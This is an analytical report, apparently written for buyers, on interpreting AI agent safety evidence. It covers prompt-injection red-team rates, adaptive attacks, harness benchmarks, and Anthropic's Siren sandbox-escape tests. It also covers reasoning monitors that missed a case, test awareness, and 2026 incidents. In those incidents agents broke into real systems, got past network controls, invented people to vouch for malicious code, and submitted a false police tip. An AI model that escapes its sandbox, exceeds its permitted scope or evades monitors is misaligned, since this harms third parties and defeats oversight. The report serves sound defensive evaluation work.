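The safeguards in use can change a result completely. In another of Anthropic's tests, professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 web environments, and an agent with a browser faced ten attempts in each. With no safeguards, at least one attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 environments. With the safeguards deployed in May, the number was 5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gives a figure of 1 for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, which combines detectors that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. (These figures, like the others in this section unless stated, are for models using extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts.)

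A buyer needs the figure for the product as they will run it. Safeguards also complicate comparisons between vendors. Anthropic often tests its own models without safeguards and other companies' models with whatever protection their public versions include. This puts Claude at a disadvantage, so the published gaps between companies reflect differences in safeguards as well as in models.

A result also covers only one kind of threat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But in tests of Claude Code and computer use, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A company worried about malicious requests from its own users would learn little from the prompt-injection results.

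Red-team results also depend on where the attackers are allowed to start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. A red team that started inside a running session would have missed all three. If the harness relies on a person to approve actions, the test should include someone who behaves like a real user. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they saw, so a test that assumes users read each request carefully will make the approval step look much more effective than it is.

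Testers also count successes in different ways. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week competition in which experts attacked Opus 4.8 and other models without knowing which was which. Each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model, and the published rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Repeating a successful attack therefore could not raise the rate, but every failed attempt lowered it. The rate is useful for comparing models in the competition, but it doesn't measure the chance that a good attack will work.

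In its system card, Anthropic describes its automated tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is less convincing for a widely sold product, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on that. Anthropic also points out that one malicious web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts and 50,000 agents read the page, the attacker can expect about 50 successes without trying any target twice.

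### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

Many published results come from a fixed attack set, a collection of attacks written in advance. A vendor can easily rerun the set to compare one release with the next. But the attacks do not change in response to the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker sees what the defence did and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), including defences whose developers had reported low attack success.

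Fixed sets also go out of date. In 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), the Gray Swan benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures given earlier, because its models had scored close to perfect for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common tests, and describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find new weaknesses. ART's replacement is harder but is still a fixed set, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

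Such a set is likely to be hardest on the models that people attacked while compiling it. Anthropic warns that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the new benchmark are not comparable with the others for this reason. The 129 browser environments have the same problem, because red-teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 101 environments against Opus 4.7 and in 81 against Opus 4.8. Some of that improvement may be due to the choice of Opus 4.7 as the target.

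In July, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the auto mode safeguard in any of the 129 environments. This is encouraging, but Anthropic does not report that the red-teamers had auto mode to practise against. The result may show only that attacks designed for a different target fail against auto mode. A more informative test would give the same red-teamers a few weeks to develop attacks against auto mode.

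Developers vary in how much they disclose about red-team results. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### EvoSafeHarness and the two benchmarks

Readers can easily compare the wrong figures from *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI models to design harnesses automatically. The system writes rules and enforcement code for one model in one field, tries them on sample tasks and attacks, and revises them after each failure. The researchers then test the best version on tasks that weren't used to design it.

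The harness had an attack success rate of 0.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and travel booking while some of the text they read contains hostile instructions. The rate reached 17.9% in another test, against an adaptive attacker. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so the results do not establish that adaptation caused the higher rate.

| | Zero attack success | Adaptive attacker |
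|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench |
| Models defended | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 |
| Attacks | One family of prewritten injections, in 285 pairings of a task with an attack | Injections that another model revises after each failure, up to 16 times |
| What counts as success | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | A judge model rates the agent's behaviour unsafe |
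| Result | 0.0% | 10.7% with the original attacks, 17.9% after 16 attempts |

The fair comparison is within Agent-SafetyBench, where adaptation raised the rate from 10.7% to 17.9%. Those percentages match 3 and 5 successes in 28 tasks, so the increase may come from only two tasks. The attacker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was one of the cheaper models in the study and could insert text in only one place, so a stronger attacker might do considerably better.

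The zero attack success rate on AgentDojo also needs careful interpretation. GLM-5.2 had a rate of 0.0% without a harness, so the benchmark could not show any benefit for that model. The harness did lower the rate for the other two models, which had rates of 20.0% and 62.1% without it. Even for them, no successes in 285 pairings does not establish that the true rate is exactly zero.

An attack success rate also means little without the agent's task completion rate, because a harness that refuses everything stops every attack. CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted data from controlling what the agent does, also had a 0.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but agents using it completed only 41.0% of their tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues' version of CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the agents completed no tasks. Agents using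 EvoSafeHarness completed 82.8% of tasks on AgentDojo and 75.0% on AgentDyn, compared with 71.5% and 73.3% with no defence.

With the harness, agents completed fewer ordinary tasks on DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark that covers file management, finance and telecoms. On average across five models, the harness reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from 40.4% to 7.4% and of harmful user requests from 50.9% to 12.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Some drops were larger. For example, Qwen3.7-plus went from completing 26 of 30 file tasks to 21, although with so few tasks, chance could explain much of the difference.

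Some attacks succeeded as often with the harness as without it. Attempts to make a finance agent send scam messages to clients worked in 9 of 15 cases either way. The agent was allowed to write to those clients, and the harm was in what the messages said. This is also why a boundary policy can't cover truthfulness.

Li and colleagues also provide good evidence that a defence can become fitted to a fixed test. Normally, a second model reviews each harness they propose for rules that depend on accidental details of the benchmark. Without this review, the harnesses scored as well or better on the tasks used for the search, but an average of 19.5 points worse on new tasks. (The score is the percentage of tasks completed minus the percentage of successful attacks.) One harness protected personal data by checking for two particular tool names, so an equivalent tool with another name would have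 bypassed the check. A vendor that tunes its product on a public benchmark may make the same mistake, and the product's score on that benchmark will not show it.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7 on ART was about 0.1% for a single attempt. After 100 "adaptive" attempts, it was 6.0% with extended thinking and 4.8% without, according to the Opus 4.8 system card.

Calling these attacks "adaptive" is generous, because the system card does not describe anyone revising them in response to Opus 4.7. Thousands of people refined them against various models in a public competition, and Gray Swan selected the ones that worked on several. The 5–6% figure is therefore closer to a result for a large fixed set of attacks than to one for an attacker who is studying this model.

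It is still useful to ask how the two figures fit together. Suppose every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, whatever happened on the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.999, so the chance that all 100 fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

The published figure is lower, but rounding could explain the difference. A rate reported as 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the same calculation could give anything from 4.9% to 13.9%. For example, a rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. The published figures for Opus 4.7 are therefore too imprecise to determine whether the attempts were independent.

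The Decoder reports clearer results from Gray Swan for the older Opus 4.5. Strong attacks broke the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The table compares these and some of the Shade results with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, tool use | About 0.1% | 100 | 4.9–13.9% | 5–6% |
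| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

In the last four rows, the reported figure is far below the expected one, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Rounding cannot explain the gap. In the computer-use test, where the agent operates a screen directly, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. About 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% does not describe any scenario.

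Something similar may have happened with Opus 4.7, whose benchmark had 19 scenarios. If every attack failed in 18 of them and 2% of attempts succeeded in the other, the average success rate would be about 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the probability of at least one success would be 87% in the weak scenario and 4.6% averaged over all 19. This is only an illustration, but both averages are close to the published figures.

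Extrapolating from an average success rate requires knowing whether the successes were spread across attempts or concentrated in one scenario. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If attacks succeed in only one of 19 scenarios, the average can't exceed 5.3%, but attackers would almost certainly succeed against a user whose work resembles that scenario. Buyers should therefore ask for the results by scenario and check those closest to their own use.

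Attempts can also depend on one another because of the attacker. Attacks in a fixed set often use similar tricks, so when one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. But an adaptive attacker can learn from early failures and make later attempts more effective, so an attack success rate measured on first attempts may be far too low for later ones.

The choice between the two measures can change how good a safeguard looks. In the coding test, safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.7 by about four-fifths, from 2.34% to 0.43%. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell by a little over half, from 24 to 10 of the 40. The success rate per attempt is the better guide to the risk from a single hostile document that an agent happens to read, while the scenario count is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

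### When the instruction comes from the user

The 24 thefts in 25 runs in Anthropic's internal exercise and the 0.1% success rate on ART come from tests of different routes of attack. The ART figures are for indirect injection, where the hostile instruction is in something the agent reads. In the exercise, an employee pasted the instruction in. Anthropic no longer reports ART's results for direct injection because, it says, those attacks involve a malicious user and its concern is with third parties. The employee was not malicious and the instruction came from a third party, so an attack like this one can fall outside both categories.

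The 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they show that this attack was very reliable, but not how many other prompts would have worked. They also don't show how often employees fall for such a request, because Anthropic describes only one who did.

The exercise tested the model and the defences meant to recognise suspicious instructions. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Anthropic's conclusion that limits on the environment would have stopped the attack is very plausible, but the 24 successes do not test it.

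An easy test would be to repeat the prompt 25 times with those limits in place. One successful theft would show that the limits were inadequate. If all 25 attempts failed, that would be good evidence that the limits stop this attack, because the prompt almost always works without them. Most red-team reports that found no successful attacks don't show how often the same attacks work without the defence, so a reader can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attacks were weak.

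The exercise also created a risk that the working prompt could reach Anthropic's own agents. When the researchers shared it on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, someone pointed out that some of those agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Weighing a claim of no escapes

CrowdStrike is a security company that uses AI agents to find and exploit software flaws. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes extensive red-team testing of these agents and reports that "none of our offensive agents have escaped their intended sandbox boundaries." The account is better than most vendors' claims in some ways. It defines escape broadly, counting data leaks, credential theft and unlimited costs, and it describes seven layers of control and acknowledges weaknesses in four. But it gives no figures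 for the tests, and readers would need more information to weigh the claim.

- How many runs took place, how long they lasted and which models took part. No escapes in 50 short runs would be weak evidence, while none in 50,000 long ones would be much stronger.
- How many of the agents were trying to get out. CrowdStrike mentions tests designed to probe for containment failures, but an agent busy with an ordinary task may never approach the boundary.
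- Which layers were on. Some may be inactive in any given experiment, so the record may combine results from several different harnesses.
- What the attackers knew. The agents receive the rules about permitted actions in their instructions. It would help to know whether any red team also had the source code of the command filter, since CrowdStrike acknowledges that an unusual command could evade it.
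- How anyone would have noticed an escape. The audit logs cover the channels that the harness monitors, and an agent that found another channel might leave no entry.
- Who decided what was "intended". Some tasks include deliberate break-ins and data transfers, which do not count as escapes. The boundary for each run should be in writing before the run begins.
- Who did the testing. CrowdStrike describes its harness as independently testable and cites an automated regression suite. Such a suite reruns known tests, so it has the same weakness as a fixed attack set.

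Red-team results depend on how the testers define escape, because an agent can cause effects outside a sandbox without breaking it. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports a July 2026 finding by the firm Pillar Security, which studied Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar found that in all four, trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on files the agent was allowed to write. Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes, while Google judged its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and left them unpatched. A red team that counted only failures of the sandbox itself could have tested all four products and reported no escapes.

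CrowdStrike's definition covers harm to the host computer by this route, if someone looked for it. CrowdStrike also calls exfiltration "impossible at the network layer", but it lets agents reach the model provider's interface, and files left Claude Cowork through an approved interface of this kind. CrowdStrike's proxy adds the login credentials itself, which may block that route. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know whether the proxy also rejects credentials supplied by an attacker, and whether any red team has tested this.

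## Judging tests of what agents do when a sandbox is weak

CrowdStrike reported that none of its agents escaped. They may have tried and failed, which would be evidence about the sandbox, or they may never have tried, which would be evidence about the agents. Researchers use "capability" for an agent's ability to escape and "propensity" for its tendency to escape when nobody has asked it to.

A claim about a harness can rest on the agent's capability or its propensity. A vendor who says that a sandbox will contain the agent whatever it tries is making a claim about capability, while one who says that the agent will respect the sandbox's limits even if there is a hole in it is making a claim about propensity. Testers measure capability by telling the model to break in or out and counting its successes. They measure propensity by giving the model an ordinary task and a way out that nobody mentions,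 then watching what it does.

Knowing whether an agent can escape a sandbox doesn't settle whether it will try, or vice versa. An agent that fails to escape when told to may still try during ordinary work, and it may succeed in a customer's weaker sandbox. An agent that could escape may work for months without doing so, until a prompt injection or a malicious user tells it to. Finding that an agent rarely tries to escape on its own is therefore evidence about the risk of model misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about the risk from attackers.

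### What the strongest models can do

Recent evidence on capability comes from Zero Energy, the hardest test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The test simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

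Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also reports that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not establish that a member of the public could break into a real company with the released model. The missing safeguards matter less for judging a sandbox, because a sandbox should contain the model even when it doesn't refuse.

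Breaking into a network and breaking out of a sandbox are different tasks, but both require finding a route the designers overlooked. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes an earlier benchmark in which models were told to break out of containers. They reliably exploited common configuration mistakes but solved none of the hardest scenarios. A buyer should assume a strong current model can find an ordinary mistake in a sandbox, but these results don't show whether it would exploit one without being told to.

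### The Siren evaluation

Anthropic built Siren to study that second question. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. Something that would help the agent finish, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service, sits outside each sandbox. The instructions never tell the agent to leave the sandbox or authorize it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape affects nothing real.

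Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, including several kinds of container and virtual machine. Anthropic combined them with different tasks and pressures, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, to make more than 1,700 scenarios. The scenarios are fixed, so every model gets the same test.

Siren distinguishes three outcomes.

- **Reaching outside.** The agent accesses, or tries to access, something beyond the sandbox.
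- **Use.** The agent uses what it finds there.
- **Misaligned use.** The agent uses it even though no reasonable reading of the task allowed that.

Suppose an agent has to repair a backup job but lacks the password for the storage server. If it searches a folder outside the sandbox and finds the password, it has reached outside. Logging in with the password is a further step, because the agent is then using what it found, and that use is misaligned if nothing in the task could reasonably be taken as permission.

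*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards that its products include. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6–1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, while the rates for Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were all between 3% and just over 5%.

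A buyer needs the Siren figure for the specific behavior that the claim rules out. The newest models misused credentials they came across at a rate of 0.6–1.6%, but they tried to read outside their workspace at a rate of 21–32%, which is far too high to rely on a claim that an agent won't do so.

Anthropic warns that Siren's rates do not predict how often agents will misuse such weaknesses in real use, and that its own mitigations do not replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Every Siren scenario contains both a hole and a lure, and most real tasks presumably do not. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains both, and the agent misuses what it finds in 1% of those. Misuse then occurs once in a million tasks. If one task in 100 contains both, misuse occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Siren estimates only how often agents misuse what they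 find when both are present. How often both are present depends on the customer's own systems.

The scenarios also vary less than you would expect from their number, since each sandbox appears in about 65 of them on average. Anthropic planted the weaknesses, and an agent might behave differently if it found one that nobody had thought of.

### Instructions that keep agents inside

Anthropic also changed the scenarios to see what affected the agents' behaviour. Some of the results below are in percentage points, and one is a percentage of the original rate.

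| Change | Effect on how often agents reached outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | A change of at most 6 points |
| Remove text that gives the agent broad authority over its machine, or tells it to search thoroughly and report what it checked | Down 23–26 points in five of the six models |
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its boundary | Down 68–96% from the original rate |
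| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Down 7–33 points |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and automatic checks on actions | Down to 0–3.7% of scenarios |

One of the six rules requires the agent to stop and say so when the task needs something it was not given. The reporting tool similarly gives an agent that finds a hole an alternative to exploiting it or giving up on the task. With all three mitigations in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

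Broad instructions mattered much more than pressure, which suggests that many of the agents treated a general grant of authority as permission to leave the sandbox. The wording of the system prompt is therefore part of the evidence. If a vendor tested an agent with careful rules about its sandbox, but a customer tells the same agent that it has full control of the machine, the escape rate the vendor measured would be too low for that customer, perhaps by a wide margin.

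Siren's scenarios contain no attacker, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if hostile text told the agent to ignore the rules.

### Automatic checks on actions

In auto mode, the third mitigation, a classifier checks each action before it runs, so the mitigation doesn't rely on the agent following rules. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocked 96–100% of the cases of misaligned use when it judged recorded actions from Siren runs offline.

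That is much better than Anthropic's earlier figure, which implied that auto mode caught about 83% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task. Some difference is expected because the two figures cover different kinds of action. But Anthropic used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it, and the catch rate may be lower on scenarios that weren't used for tuning. The agent also can't respond to a block in a replay. In live use, it might try another route, which the classifier would also have to catch.

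Real incidents provide a small but valuable check on these tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models doing security exercises attacked real systems because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three main incidents. The cyber classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and Anthropic's new live monitors also catch such behaviour reliably. None of these classifiers or monitors was running at the time. Three incidents are too few to give a useful rate, but a buyer who had seen only the 96–100% figure would probably not have expected a miss.

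Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards. They caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor that relies on the agent's account can repeat the agent's mistake, so a safety case should not count the monitor and the agent's own judgment as independent protections. A check based only on the destination of each connection would not have had this weakness.

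### Replicating the 2026 incidents

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to study the behaviour in more than a few transcripts. In one simulation, the model must retrieve a secret from a target machine, but the only solution is outside the permitted scope, on a realistic imitation of the internet. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in this simulation roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

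This is a large improvement, although 30% is still a high rate for severely harmful actions. Anthropic says that uncertainty about its set-up makes it difficult to know how concerning the rate is. In every case, the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. That is limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 wrongly stated the same thing during the real incident.

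In another set of experiments, the researchers tested what would have changed the models' behaviour by returning to a point in an incident's transcript, editing what the model had just seen, and letting it continue. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan, they added evidence that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from taking its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

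Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It had already recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, it engaged with the company's site about 69% of the time. The rate was almost the same, 67%, when a record showed that the business was long established. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, mostly for actions that only read data, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

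These experiments also give a reason to be cautious about relying on rules in a system prompt. When a reminder of the permitted scope came immediately before the action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn separated the two, and in 40% when three did. The model was already pursuing a harmful plan in these reruns, so rules stated at the outset may hold up better. But the runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which leaves many turns for a rule to lose its influence. An operator who plans to let agents work that long should ask for test results from runs of similar length.

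A model's propensity varies with the situation, so no single number can describe it. When Anthropic had other models take over at the decisive points of past incidents, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun of the Mythos 5 incident but in almost no reruns of an incident involving an internal research model.

### What test awareness does to the results

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a capable agent may change its behaviour or conceal its capabilities when it detects monitoring. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in Siren and the replications would carry over to ordinary use.

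Anthropic measures test awareness by having an investigator review transcripts of its audits with tools for reading the model's internal state. A judge then scores how clearly that state shows the model treating the situation as a test and how far this shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

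The complaint is a good one, because an agent that recognises a test could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In Siren, an agent that suspects a trap may stay inside the sandbox, which would make the measured rate too low. The rate in the incident replications could be too high, because an agent that recognises a simulation may decide that an attack will hurt nobody.

Anthropic has not fully established why misaligned use fell from 25.8% in Mythos 5 to 1.6% or less in the newest models. Its researchers think that training on respecting boundaries may have helped. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a blog commentary, reports that they also raise the possibility that newer models suspect they are being tested. A similar question came up after AISI's own tests of Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the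 model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or test awareness.

Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an OpenClaw agent that identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends sending monitoring data out through a one-way channel so that the agent never sees what the monitor has found. This keeps the monitoring from revealing the test, but an artificial-looking task could still reveal it.

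A more practical approach is to vary how real the situation looks and see whether the behaviour changes. For Mythos 5, stronger evidence that the situation was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did, so believing it was in a test probably explains only part of its behaviour. The same experiment on Mythos 5.2 in Siren's scenarios would be more useful to a buyer, because that model's low rate might depend on recognising a test.

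Tests can also miss behaviour because nobody thought of the right situation. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. The audits had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has now added such exercises, and it runs Siren on new models before deployment. Both will make the known failures easier to detect if they recur, but Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain.

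### When the model changes

Evidence about capability can go out of date quickly. On a network like Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no successful attacks, while GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in every completed run. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Naming the model may not be specific enough, because versions of the same model can differ in capability. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that network before, including the version Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

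Propensity can improve or worsen from one model to the next. It improved a great deal between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but Mythos 5 was worse than some of its predecessors. When Anthropic replayed the decision that led to the Mythos 5 incident, the older Opus 4.8 declined to proceed in about 80% of reruns and Mythos 5 in about 23%. A customer who relied on Opus 4.8's results when upgrading to Mythos 5 would have been badly misled.

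Changing to another developer's model doesn't avoid the problem. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes agents that looked for leaked answers during routine training, including one that tried to get around new access controls. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the problem may be hard to get rid of, since agents from more than one company have behaved this way and no single training method can explain it.

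A sandbox may have held only because the old model could not find a way out. If the new model can find one, safety depends on whether it escapes, which the old capability test did not measure. A vendor who changes the model should therefore repeat the tests of both whether the model can escape and whether it does when it can, using the system prompt and safeguards that customers will run.

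## Judging incident records and incident-free operation

A test covers only the situations that somebody thought to set up. Real use covers many more, so a vendor may offer months of operation without an incident as evidence that a harness works. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a reason to be careful with such evidence. By July 22, Claude models had used some of its security exercises to break into real organisations' systems four times, starting in January, but neither Anthropic nor the company that built those exercises knew about it.

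A clean incident record can mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed. To tell which, a buyer needs to know how hard someone looked for failures and how much exposure there was, meaning use in which a failure could have happened.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises, left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems they found online. When the network configuration failed, few other protections remained, because the safeguards Anthropic applies to its released models were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security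 efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the network configuration, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended.

Agents in OpenAI's evaluation environment worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and got software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, used them to get past the network controls and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their exercises.

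OpenAI's response to early warnings also failed. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages on the service and getting internet access they were not supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the service and shut it down. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

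Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security signals. The company could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI made the connection three days later, when an alert about different activity led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

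AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. No barrier failed, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI had no limit on where the agents could connect and no monitor built to watch the runs. Its general security monitoring detected the activity because the agent had used an anonymity network, so a less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of the alert.

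Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact.

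Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on random web pages, and that the model submitted a form giving police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The written rules had a gap, and no other control stopped the submission. The tip ended up as spam, and nobody investigated it.

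| Case | When it began | When the operator knew | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | July 24 | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | A search of transcripts that the first search had missed |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 8 (internet access), July 11 (break-in) | July 20 | An alert about other activity, then contact with Hugging Face |
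| AISI's exercise | July 25 | July 28 | General security monitoring |
| False police tip | July 18 | Up to two months later | Anthropic's investigation of its models' actions |

The delays ranged from three days to about seven months. The most recent part of any clean record is therefore the least reliable, because problems from that period may not have been discovered yet. A vendor that reports no incidents in the past quarter should also say how long its earlier incidents took to find.

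### Anthropic's search for incidents

Anthropic began looking for incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. To work quickly, it had an AI agent search 141,006 runs of security evaluations in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had found three incidents by the next day.

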